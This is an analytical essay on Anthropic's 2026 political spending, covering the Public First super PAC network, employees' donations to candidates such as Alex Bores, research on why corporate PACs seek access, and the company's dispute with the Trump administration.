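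Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and Leading the Future set out to make an example of him in the Democratic primary of 23 June. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, 57 percent of everything the Public First network spent on federal candidates in the whole campaign. (Citation Needed gives $13.2 million, which would make the Democratic share in the table 68 percent.) Allied groups brought the total on his side to $19 million, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts spending by both sides at $27 million.

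Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote with $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

The $15 million was spent to help one of the two leading candidates, both Democrats, beat the other in a Manhattan district that was certain to elect a Democrat. The money could not have changed the number of Democrats in Congress, so it is hard to count as a gift to the Democratic Party.

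The network also had little say in which race it spent on. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that spending like this is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that writing AI laws without the industry was dangerous, while Public First wanted to show that it would protect those who did. Once Leading the Future had picked a Democrat to attack, the network had to defend a Democrat or abandon its message. If the target had been a Republican state legislator who had written a similar law, much of that $15 million might have counted as spending for Republicans.

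### The Republicans it backed

The network's spending suggests that "AI safeguards" was not simply a respectable name for helping Democrats, because little of it went to seats that Democrats could take from Republicans. The network spent $1.43 million, about 5 percent of its total, on three such races. It spent $599,445 of that against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and the rest supporting Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Democrats won all three. The network spent slightly more, $1.49 million, on a single Republican, Carlos De La Cruz of Texas.

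Neither network showed much interest in contests between the parties. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

Blackburn is a good test case because she is clearly a conservative. She opposed an effort in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws, which put her on Anthropic's side on that question and against many in her own party. Her race was for a state office, so the FEC's totals leave out any spending on it and may slightly understate the network's support for Republicans.

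Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, agrees with Anthropic on a different policy. In December 2025 he and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Defending Our Values spent $262,625 supporting Ricketts, who held his seat in November against an independent, Dan Osborn. The network deserves little of the credit, because the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). But a group that cared mainly about weakening the Republican majority would not have spent anything on Ricketts.

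The policy explanation fits some Republicans on the list better than others. Celeste Maloy of Utah, for whom the network spent $998,739, once worked for Chris Stewart and succeeded him in Congress, and loyalty may have counted for as much as her views on AI. One critic, commenting under Transformer's article on the network's donors, accused the network of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety". If that is true of some of them, the network may have been paying to look bipartisan or to gain goodwill it hoped to use later, and neither motive would amount to a preference for Democrats.

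A better argument for doubt is that the parties are moving apart on AI. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", according to a CNBC report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The November results may have widened the gap. Gage lists four of the network's Republicans who lost, including De La Cruz, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats. With fewer Republican allies in Congress, a donor who cares only about AI rules could end up giving mostly to Democrats.

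Anthropic chose none of these candidates, and under its own restriction its money could not pay for their campaigns, but it did choose the group. Many nonprofits on the left would have accepted $20 million to campaign for AI regulation. Anthropic gave the money to one that had a Republican co-founder and was already supporting Blackburn on the day the company announced the gift. Five months later, it gave the group another $20 million.

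## Where Anthropic's employees sent their own money in 2026

Anthropic gave its $40 million on the condthat it not be spent on elections, but its employees' personal donations had no such restriction. By October 2026, employees had given $5.29 million to candidates and committees involved in the fight over AI policy, about 27 times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates. About nine-tenths of the employees' money went to help Democrats, mostly in races against other Democrats.

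### From $880,000 to $5.29 million

By the end of March, Transformer had counted about $880,000 from 302 donations. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election, and the median donor had given $6,500 in total. Three employees had given more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000 respectively.

Sums like these are unusual for salaried staff. Transformer attributed them partly to pay, which at AI companies often reaches the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions, and partly to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use their money and effort to do the most good. The movement is strong among AI researchers around San Francisco, and members of LessWrong, a web forum popular with the same people, had urged each other to support particular candidates. Direct gifts are also more useful to a campaign than the same amount given to a super PAC, because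 the campaign can spend them on staff, rallies or whatever else it needs.

The second count, Transformer's tracker, had listed $5.29 million from Anthropic's staff by October. Of that, $3.15 million went to the Public First super PAC in six gifts. A single machine learning researcher gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores. AnthroPAC received $360,074, and the two party arms of the Public First network received about $100,000 each.

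The remaining $780,000 went directly to seven candidates for Congress, all Democrats. Bores received $263,000, Scott Wiener of San Francisco $202,199 and Manny Rutinel of Colorado $191,863. Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, both running for the Senate in Michigan, received $63,000 and $28,600. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Colin Allred of Texas received less than $20,000 each.

Transformer's tracker covers some Republican candidates, so its coverage does not explain the absence of Republicans here. Its page for Google's staff shows $18,500 for Senator Pete Ricketts and $750 for two other Republicans, together about 7 percent of that page's total.

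But the tracker covers only committees and candidates that Transformer classes as AI-related. It doesn't list Tom Brown's $250,000 gift to a Republican super PAC, for instance. Going by how much Bores and Wiener have received since March, the seven candidates can have received no more than about $620,000 by the end of that month. So at least $250,000 of the $880,000 in the March count must have gone to recipients that the tracker omits, and they could belong to either party. Small gifts are also missing, though they would add little to totals this large.

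Transformer is also connected to Anthropic through its main donor, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that Curi says has close ties to many of Anthropic's leading figures. But the tracker copies its amounts from FEC records, so anyone can check them.

### The money for Bores

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for the second quarter, lists six gifts from Anthropic's staff. Dario Amodei gave $1 million on 4 May. Five employees gave another $2.15 million in June, including $400,000 from Jan Leike, who until May led the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The six gifts made up 92 percent of what the super PAC raised that quarter, and $250,000 from an engineer at Google DeepMind made up most of the rest.

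That quarter Public First transferred $3.3 million, all of it to the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, whose main project was the campaign for Bores. The timing suggests that the June gifts were meant to help him. Four employees gave nearly all of the $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. Public First sent Jobs and Democracy $2 million on 12 June, and New York's Democrats voted on 23 June.

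Amodei's gift followed the same route. Public First started the quarter with $446,000 and received almost nothing except his $1 million before 8 June, but by 3 June it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm. At least $850,000 of his money must therefore have gone there. Nobody outside the network knows whether he asked for that. Public First did not report the gifts until 15 July, three weeks after the primary.

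As much as $4.3 million, or four-fifths of everything on the tracker, may have gone towards electing Bores, who lost. That figure counts all the staff money that went to Public First and Jobs and Democracy, along with Dream NYC's $790,000 and the direct gifts.

Two employees gave $105,000 to Defending Our Values, the network's Republican arm. Leike gave $100,000 of that and the same amount to Jobs and Democracy, but his direct gifts to candidates on the tracker all went to Democrats.

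### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Brown is the clear exception among the founders. His $250,000 went to the Senate Leadership Fund, which works to elect a Republican majority in the Senate. Shultz found two more gifts in state records. Brown gave $5,300 in September to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. He also appears to have given $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local office in Texas. The form for the second gift lists the donor as an "engineer", not a co-founder, but the name, middle initial, employer and city all match.

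Brown's earlier donations were few and all Democratic. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that he gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and $250 to a long-shot candidate in Virginia in 2021. In 2022 he gave $2,900, then the maximum, to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon Democrat with rich supporters in the effective altruism movement. Shultz found no federal donations by Brown's wife, the entrepreneur Michelle Valentine, before April 2026, when she began giving to Republicans and made more than half a dozen maximum donations in a month.

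Shultz called this a "conveniently timed rebrand". Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March, its leaders were trying to repair relations with the White House, and Brown was reportedly the founder doing much of the talking. The Wall Street Journal, which Shultz quotes, reported that the couple had privately described themselves as allies of the Republican Party who wanted "to establish relationships in Washington".

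Brown may simply have changed his mind. His earlier gifts totaled only $3,185 over six years, so he had little political history to abandon, and plenty of people in technology have moved right since 2016. Still, Shultz is probably right that the timing was not a coincidence. Concern about AI policy could explain the gift to Blackburn, who had fought to preserve state AI laws, but she had already won her primary and was heading for an easy victory in November. It explains the other two gifts even less well. The Senate Leadership Fund supports Republicans whether or not they want AI rules, and local officials in Texas have little to do with AI policy.

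Trump's allies predicted in April that Anthropic's quarrel with the administration would push its money further towards Democrats. If Shultz's reading is right and Brown was giving to please the White House, the quarrel pushed his money the other way.

### State races

Federal records also leave out campaigns for state office, where Anthropic's staff gave heavily. The largest known sum went to Xavier Becerra, a Democrat running for governor of California. Paviour reports in *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks* that a dozen employees gave the $470,000. That is about $39,000 each, roughly California's limit on one person's gifts to a candidate for governor in a single election. Becerra received slightly more than the combined direct gifts to Bores and Wiener.

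Becerra is not known for work on AI, so the gifts to him look less like a reward for a particular law than the gifts to Bores do. But California's governor can sign or veto the most important state AI bills in the country. Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first such bill in 2024 and signed a milder version a year later. Even a donor who cared only about AI would have had good reason to want access to the next governor.

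Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the donations came while the state's legislators were considering new AI safety rules.

Some of the state money went to Blackburn, a Republican. Shultz found that other Anthropic executives and employees, some of them apparently liberal, had given to her in a single week in late June, when she was in a hard primary. Unlike Brown's gifts, these came when she needed the money. Shultz suspected a fundraiser or some other coordination.

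Anthropic also gave company money in California, where companies may donate to parties and candidates for state office. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's analysis, summarised in 星島日報's *AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足* (2026), the company gave $850,000 to the California Democratic Party and about $100,000 to Democratic candidates for the legislature. This is better evidence for the doubters than anything in Breitbart's count, because the company itself chose to give to a party. It is still limited evidence, because Democrats have large majorities in both houses of the legislature, and a company that wants to influence California's AI laws has to deal with them whatever it thinks of their other policies.

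### A rough party split

Nobody seems to have published a full party breakdown of what Anthropic's employees gave in 2025 and 2026. The closest is Breitbart's count from March, in which 82 percent of employees' money went to Democrats, but most of the money came later. The table below totals the personal gifts whose amounts are known, leaving out AnthroPAC and the Massachusetts donations.

| Recipient | From Anthropic's staff | Side |
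|---|---|---|
| Public First super PAC | $3.15 million | Passed on to the Democratic arm |
| Dream NYC | $790,000 | Democratic |
| Seven candidates for Congress | $780,000 | Democratic |
| Xavier Becerra | $470,000 | Democratic |
| Jobs and Democracy | $100,000 | Democratic |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $250,000 | Republican |
| Defending Our Values | $105,000 | Republican |
| Project Red TX and Marsha Blackburn, from Brown | $30,300 | Republican |

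On these figures, 93 percent of the money helped Democrats. Public First supports both parties, and leaving out the gifts to it lowers the share to 85 percent. Tracing the missing gifts could change either figure, and including the other employees' donations to Blackburn would shift both slightly towards Republicans.

Two senior people, Brown and Leike, gave all but $5,000 of the Republican money in the table. It is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the staff, whose known gifts were almost entirely Democratic.

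### Party loyalty or AI policy

Bores and Wiener received 60 percent of the direct gifts on the tracker. A donor whose main aim was to elect Democrats would have had little reason to send Bores $7,000, the maximum for a primary and general election combined, because he was running in a safe Democratic seat. Wiener's seat in San Francisco was just as safe, and his chief rival, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat.

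Their records on AI explain the choice much better. Wiener, like Bores, had written a state AI law. His law, California's SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices. Rutinel, the third-largest recipient, was a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. Together, the three state legislators received 84 percent of the direct gifts.

In Michigan, at least three Anthropic employees gave $7,000 to McMorrow and another $7,000 to El-Sayed, her rival for the Democratic nomination. Those donors may have wanted an ally in the Senate whichever of the two won, or they may have liked both, but they were not choosing between the parties.

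Party loyalty is a more plausible explanation for the gifts in Michigan and Colorado, since Republicans could realistically have won both seats. Rutinel was running for the Colorado seat held by Gabe Evans, whom the Public First network also opposed. The candidates in those two states received $283,000, a little over a third of the direct gifts.

Using the tracker to settle the matter is also circular. Transformer chose the recipients for their connection to AI, so the donors it lists were bound to look interested in AI. Someone who gave $7,000 to Bores and $50,000 to the Democratic National Committee would appear only as a supporter of Bores. In the broader March count, Bores and Wiener had received only about a third of the money.

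In October, people at Anthropic and elsewhere who fund AI safety candidates described to Curi a motive that fits neither explanation exactly. They said they gave mainly because they feared that money from the AI industry would frighten candidates into silence, not because of party or any specific policy. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gave to both parties, said he started donating after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. People seldom describe their own motives as partisan, so these accounts are weak evidence on their own, but they match where the money went. Leading the Future attacked Bores harder than it attacked anyone else, and Anthropic's staff spent more on defending him than on everyone else combined.

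The policy explanation does not easily account for the absence of Republicans like Ricketts, who shared Anthropic's position on chip exports. He received six donations from Google's staff, but the tracker shows none from Anthropic's. If AI policy were all that mattered to these donors, at least a few would have given to someone like him. It seems that a candidate's record on AI decides which Democrat gets the money, but is seldom enough to persuade most of the staff to fund a Republican.

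### The same candidates at OpenAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was on the other side. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $17,100 to Democrats and $14,000 to Republicans, according to 星島日報.

OpenAI's staff gave to the same people as Anthropic's. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) found from federal filings up to June that 16 OpenAI employees had given Bores $86,000 and 17 had given Wiener $93,000. A member of OpenAI's technical staff gave Dream NYC $200,000. Two others gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group funded by technology workers that spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores.

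In all, OpenAI's staff gave about $490,000 to Bores's campaign and groups supporting him, while Leading the Future was spending millions to defeat him, partly with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The staff gave far less than Brockman, but their objections had influence inside the company. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman told staff he no longer intended to give Leading the Future a planned second $25 million, describing the affair as "so much of a distraction". Curi attributed the decision partly to an internal revolt.

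People at both companies chose the same candidates, so Anthropic's leaders probably did not have to persuade anyone to support Bores. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that workers like these have hard-to-replace skills and can risk disagreeing with their employers. Anthropic's employees did not need to disagree, because Amodei was funding the same cause.

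The comparison does less to rule out party loyalty, since OpenAI's staff live in the same liberal city and may well vote the same way. Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups Anthropic's employees funded, also made an openly partisan case. Its head, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that Republican leaders and the Trump administration were on the wrong side of public opinion on AI, and that Democrats should step in "boldly". But some Democrats complained that her group was opposing members of their own party and might help elect Republicans.

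An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens" and decide for themselves how to take part in politics. Under OpenAI's policy, staff who donate likewise speak for themselves. Both statements describe the law accurately, and there is no evidence that Anthropic told any of its engineers whom to support. The clusters of gifts in June show that some donors were acting together, but friends and colleagues can do that without their employer's help.

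The phrase fits the founders less well. When a chief executive gives $1 million to a super PAC that campaigns for his company's policies, or a co-founder who deals with the White House starts giving to the president's party, politicians will reasonably assume that the company's interests were part of the reason.

Leike and more than twenty other employees who had given to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel also gave the full $5,000 to AnthroPAC, even though news reports had said that the committee would support Republicans too.

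## Why a company's PAC often gives differently from its staff

The boards of corporate PACs usually have different goals from those their donors have when giving personally. At most large American companies, PAC donations differ so much from employees' personal donations that the staff's politics are a poor guide to the PAC's.

### From an employee's pay to a campaign

A company may ask its "restricted class" for PAC donations as often as it likes. This group includes managers, salaried professionals, shareholders and their families. It leaves out most workers at a car factory but probably includes nearly everyone at Anthropic, because the federal rules count engineers and lawyers as professionals. Foreign citizens who are not permanent residents may not donate or help choose the recipients, which affects an AI company more than most employers because so many AI researchers come from abroad.

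Every request for a donation must state the fund's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse. The company may suggest an amount if it makes clear that employees can give more, less or nothing. It may not reimburse donors through a bonus or an expense account, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Employees may still find it awkward to refuse a request from their employer.

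Anthropic may cover AnthroPAC's running costs, such as accountants, lawyers and fundraising. According to FEC training material, company money may not cover the PAC's income tax or any contribution to a candidate. Contributions include help in kind, so Anthropic could not pay a candidate's caterer, for example.

The law requires a PAC to have a treasurer but lets the company decide who picks the recipients. Executives and lobbyists commonly choose them, and few donors take part. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, surveyed people who had given to their employers' PACs and found that 90 percent had no official role in running the PAC.

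A PAC must report every gift it makes to a candidate and name everyone who has given it more than $200 in a year. The last regular report before the 3 November election covered the period to 14 October, and the next was not due until 3 December. Transformer's total of $198,250 for AnthroPAC, dated 1 December, may therefore leave out gifts from the last three weeks of the campaign.

### Why so many gifts were exactly $3,500

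Most of AnthroPAC's largest gifts to candidates were for $3,500. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*, that is the most a PAC may give a candidate per election before it becomes a "multicandidate" committee, which can give $5,000. To qualify, a PAC must have been registered for six months, received donations from more than 50 people and given to at least five federal candidates.

AnthroPAC had enough donors. Anthropic's staff had paid in $360,074 by October, which takes at least 73 people at a maximum of $5,000 each. It must have supported enough candidates too, since five could not lawfully have received anything close to the $198,250 it gave. Only the six-month wait held it back, until 3 October, a month before the vote.

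Until then, a cheque for $3,500 did not indicate lukewarm support. The rule does not explain gifts made after 3 October, but few of those can have reached the public record by 1 December. In the period up to 14 October, AnthroPAC could have written a larger cheque on only eleven or twelve days.

The law firm Perkins Coie points out that when a PAC qualifies for the higher limit, the most it can give a national party committee falls from $44,300 a year to $15,000. This matters little to most corporate PACs, which mainly want to support individual lawmakers. But a PAC whose real aim was to help one party would have had good reason to send that party a large cheque before October.

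### Giving for access

On 7 March 2025, Google's PAC, NetPAC, gave $5,000 each to the campaign and the leadership PAC of Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much of technology policy. NetPAC also gave $5,000 each to the campaign and the leadership PAC of Lisa McClain, a member of the House Republican leadership, and $5,000 to Darrell Issa, who chairs a subcommittee on the internet and intellectual property. These gifts appear in a Google disclosure that the news site NOTUS has posted.

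The next election was twenty months away, so the money can't have had much to do with winning it. Political scientists call this access-seeking giving, which means donating to be heard by lawmakers in office, whatever their party, rather than to change who wins. These donations tend to go to incumbents in safe seats, committee chairs and the majority party, and they shift when power changes hands.

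*Avenues of influence* (Bonica 2016) compared corporate PACs with the people who run the companies. It covered 4,493 chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies and found political donations by 3,736 of them. In a typical campaign, well over three-quarters of the money from these executives and directors came from people who had previously given at least 90 percent of their donations to one party. For corporate PACs, 2 to 3 percent of the money came from PACs with such a one-sided record.

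The difference was especially clear after Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006. The table shows the share of donations that went to Republicans before and after.

| Campaign | Majority in Congress | Corporate PACs | Chief executives and directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Republican | 65% | 48% |
| 2007–08 | Democratic | about 50% | 61% |
| 2009–10 | Democratic | about 50% | 91% |

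Large gifts to outside groups account for much of the 91 percent, so that number exaggerates how many executives favoured Republicans. Even so, the PACs moved towards the new majority while executives at the same companies moved away from it.

Bonica also tested two explanations of each donor's choices, one based only on the distance between the donor's politics and the candidate's, and the other only on signs of the candidate's power, such as holding office, being likely to win and belonging to the majority. Power was the better predictor for 680 of 1,193 corporate PACs and politics for 111, while neither was clearly better for the rest. Among the executives and directors, politics was the better predictor for 397 and power for 27.

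The data end in 2012, and engineers may give differently from directors. But Bonica ran the same test on 5,000 randomly chosen individual donors, and they were even less interested in power. Politics was the better predictor of giving for 4,223 of them, and power for 90. *Donation Motivations* (Barber 2016) also found "dramatic differences" between individuals' and PACs' giving, at both state and federal level.

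Most companies treat their PAC as a small aid to their lobbyists. In 2009 and 2010, by Bonica's figures, corporations spent $5.18 billion on federal lobbying, 21 times the $246 million they spent through federal PACs. Anthropic looks typical, since its $3.57 million of lobbying in the first half of 2026 was 18 times what AnthroPAC had given to candidates by December. AnthroPAC is also small compared with other corporate PACs. Enterprise, the car rental firm, is fiftieth on the FEC's *Top 50 Corporate PACs by Contributions to Candidates and Other Committees* and gave $621,800 through its PAC in 2025 alone.

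### Whether donors get a hearing

It is hard to show that donations buy access, because lawmakers like to meet people who agree with them, and those people are also the most likely to donate. Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices, all of one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen CREDO members in each district, all of them political donors, had agreed to attend. The researchers chose at random which offices would learn that the visitors were donors.

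Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices knew the visitors were donors. The visitors had not necessarily given to the lawmaker they were asking to see, so a record of donating to anyone may help. If that holds for companies, AnthroPAC's donations could help Anthropic get meetings even with lawmakers who never received one.

The visitors in the experiment, though, were constituents whom the offices had probably never heard of, whereas a leading AI company can get many meetings without giving money. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying records, notes that lawmakers need useful information as well as campaign support, and Anthropic can offer plenty of information about AI.

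Earlier research was also much less clear. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review in which more than 75 percent of the studies of campaign money were inconclusive or contradicted each other. Their own experiment measured meetings, not votes, so it doesn't show whether a donor who gets a meeting changes anyone's mind.

This disagreement hardly matters for predicting what AnthroPAC would do. Corporate PACs give as if access were worth paying for, and a new PAC that hires experienced Washington staff will probably do the same.

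### Donors who can stop paying

A PAC's board cannot ignore its donors entirely, because they can stop giving. Li, the New York University scholar who commented in Mission Local on OpenAI's staff, argues that a PAC therefore has to compromise between the party split that buys the most access and the one its donors prefer.

In mathematical terms, the PAC wants to maximize r(R) × D(R), where R is the share of its money that goes to Republicans, r(R) is the access each dollar buys, and D(R) is the amount staff donate. Suppose access is best when 60 percent goes to Republicans and fundraising is best at 10 percent. Moving slightly above 10 percent improves access with almost no loss of donations, and moving slightly below 60 percent raises donations with almost no loss of access. The best split is therefore between the two, where a further small increase in the Republican share would reduce donations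 by the same percentage as it improved access.

How far a liberal staff pulls the PAC from 60 towards 10 depends on how strongly donors react. Li measured this with donation records from 1990 to 2016, following the same people as their PACs changed whom they supported. The online appendix to *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* estimates that if a PAC switched from supporting only Democrats to supporting only Republicans, the most extreme change possible, a Democratic donor's chance of making a recorded gift would fall by about 8 percentage points relative to a Republican donor's. That is substantial, since the average chance was 15 percent, but few PACs ever change that much.

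Another version of the analysis produced an effect twice as large, but it is less trustworthy. In that version, future changes in a PAC's giving seemed to predict what donors were already doing, so it failed a standard check.

Li then ran an experiment in which donors read two fundraising letters from their employer's PAC. Each letter listed nine invented legislators, of whom two, five or eight were Republicans, and asked how much the donor would give. Among donors known to have a PAC at work, slightly under half offered to give money. Raising the number of legislators from the donor's own party from two to eight increased the chance of an offer by about 13 percentage points.

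If donors of both parties react equally strongly, these results give a rough estimate of how many donors an all-Democratic PAC would lose by switching from giving only to Democrats to an even split. The estimate is about an eighth based on the real donations and a fifth based on the experiment. That loss matters, but a board that valued access to Republicans could easily accept it.

Donors have only a loose idea of how their PACs divide the money, although Li concluded that they know. The correlation between their guesses and the real split was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. AnthroPAC's donors are probably better informed, since many follow AI politics closely and reporters have been reporting its gifts.

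Some PACs also don't need all the money they can raise. The median PAC in Li's data spent 98.6 percent of what it took in during a campaign, but Google's is an exception. ProPublica's *Google Llc Netpac* shows that it raised $967,882 for the 2024 elections, spent $737,500 and finished with $2.2 million in the bank. By October, AnthroPAC had also received about $160,000 more from staff than it had given to candidates. If a few angry donors had quit, it would not have had to cancel anything in 2026, although the board might have worried about 2028.

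### When staff have changed a PAC's giving

After a mob stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, companies came under pressure to stop supporting the 147 Republicans in Congress who had voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory. IGCC's *Will Big Business Protect Democracy* describes a CNN survey of 280 large companies that had donated to those members. Thirty-six said they would stop giving to them, 87 paused all federal donations and 157 announced no change.

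Li and DiSalvo (2023) found that a company was more likely to publicly refuse to donate to the objectors if its executives, employees and customers leaned Democratic. According to the records, the companies kept their word, at least in 2021.

Microsoft's staff were among those who objected. In January 2021 the company's president, Brad Smith, told them that the PAC mattered for access, because its cheques, though small, got Microsoft invited to events where politicians meet their supporters. The following month, after consulting employees, Microsoft suspended its PAC's gifts for the entire 2022 campaign to members of Congress who had voted against certifying the 2020 election, but it continued to support other Republicans.

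Public anger can have a similar effect without any pressure from staff. *The Price of Political Ties*, which covers corporate PACs' gifts to House candidates from 2000 to 2024, found that contributions to Republicans fell by 70.3 percent after fatal school shootings. The PACs were selective about whom they dropped, and the decline was temporary.

In all of these cases, the PACs were avoiding politicians who had become embarrassing. None of the cases shows a liberal workforce turning a company's PAC into a Democratic one.

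### Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

The large technology companies are the best comparison for Anthropic, because their staff are about as liberal. Pardes and Burke found that 15 percent of staff donations at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans, and even that was high for those companies. The Information, the technology news site that published their count, put the share at 8 percent in the 2018 campaign and 5 percent in 2020.

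Apple has no PAC. The PACs of Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have usually split their money fairly evenly between the parties, though they shifted somewhat towards Democrats after January 2021. If Google's PAC had given the way its staff do, Republicans like Guthrie and McClain could have expected almost nothing from it.

The usual explanation for the balance is that companies want access to both parties, whatever their staff think. Bonica suggests another, that companies avoid taking sides because their leaders disagree with each other. Most of the boardrooms Bonica studied contained both liberals and conservatives, and each board's combined personal donations looked much like a corporate PAC's. Labour unions, by contrast, campaign openly for Democrats, and none of the 35 union leaders whose records Bonica checked had ever given to a Republican.

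If company PACs give differently from staff to gain access to politicians, AnthroPAC should behave like any other company's PAC. But if the difference comes from disagreement among leaders, the PAC of a company whose leaders nearly all support Democrats might behave more like a union's.

The technology companies' record favours the explanation that PACs give to gain access, since their staff disagree so little about parties. But their executives may be more divided than their engineers. Citation Needed lists gifts for the 2026 elections by Meta's PAC and by individual executives. Joel Kaplan, who runs Meta's global affairs, gave $7,000 to Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska and $5,000 to Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, both Republicans. The PAC gave the same two men $2,500 and $4,000, respectively. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, gave $10,000 to the committee that works to elect House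 Democrats.

Anthropic has less of this variety. Tom Brown is the only founder known to give to Republicans, and he started in 2026. If AnthroPAC's board is bipartisan, as The Hill described it, it could supply some of the disagreement that the company's leadership lacks.

### A forecast for AnthroPAC

A forecaster in April 2026 who knew only that AnthroPAC was a corporate PAC should have expected it to give at least half its money to Republicans, because they controlled both houses of Congress. In Bonica's data, corporate PACs gave Republicans 65 percent in 2005–06, the last time the party held both houses before a midterm defeat. The forecaster should have lowered the estimate to about half because Anthropic is a technology company, and a little further because of how its staff vote. A sensible guess would have been 40 to 50 percent for Republicans. A share below a third would suggest an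 influence stronger than the usual effect of a liberal staff.

A small group of Anthropic's donors could influence how its PAC gives. Leike and more than twenty other employees gave AnthroPAC the maximum after supporting Bores, Scott Wiener or Manny Rutinel. Together they contributed at least $110,000, about 30 percent of what staff had paid in by October. No group that small could matter as much at Google or Microsoft. People who spend this much of their own money on politics are likely to read the list of recipients, and they could leave the PAC together.

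On the other hand, employees joined the PAC after reading that it would support both parties, and they had other ways to help the candidates they cared about most. An engineer who has already given Bores $7,000 does not need the PAC to give to him too, and may be content for it to fund Republicans whom the engineer would never support personally.

The policy test that the Washington Examiner reported would also set AnthroPAC apart from a typical corporate PAC, which tries to stay on good terms with whoever writes the laws, including lawmakers who disagree with it.

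Donating for access also depends on the people in power being willing to listen. Google could send Guthrie $10,000 and expect a polite reception. But when Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, so a Republican lawmaker who took the PAC's money risked annoying the White House.

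## The dispute with the Trump administration

The risk to Republicans of taking AnthroPAC's money depended on how angry the White House was with Anthropic, which changed a good deal during 2026. On 27 February, Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Seven weeks later, senior White House officials were discussing joint projects with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon did not soften its position, and in September a federal appeals court sided with it.

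The doubters took this quarrel as a reason to expect cheques for Democrats, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to court Republicans.

### Earlier quarrels

Amodei criticized Trump online in 2018 and again in 2024, when he urged his Facebook friends to vote for Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a feudal warlord. Anthropic also hired several Biden administration officials, including Ben Buchanan, who had advised the White House on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. But Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined the company's board in February 2026, two weeks before its relations with the Trump administration collapsed.

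The first clash over policy concerned state AI laws. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, Scott Wiener's bill in California. Trump kept trying to block state AI laws, and in December he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Anthropic and the White House disagreed about this, but it is odd to call the disagreement partisan when nearly every Republican senator had voted the way Anthropic wanted.

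On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, who was still running AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company gets its industry's rules written to suit itself. Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

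Amodei published a reply a week later. He listed Trump policies that Anthropic had backed, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and mentioned the company's work for the Pentagon. He wrote that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, and that SB 53 could hardly crush start-ups because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He was right about the exemption, but it answered only part of Sacks's complaint, which was about state laws in general, not just SB 53.

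Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, but he later laughed at AnthroPAC. The two reactions are hard to reconcile, because a company with that aim would have courted the Republicans then in power.

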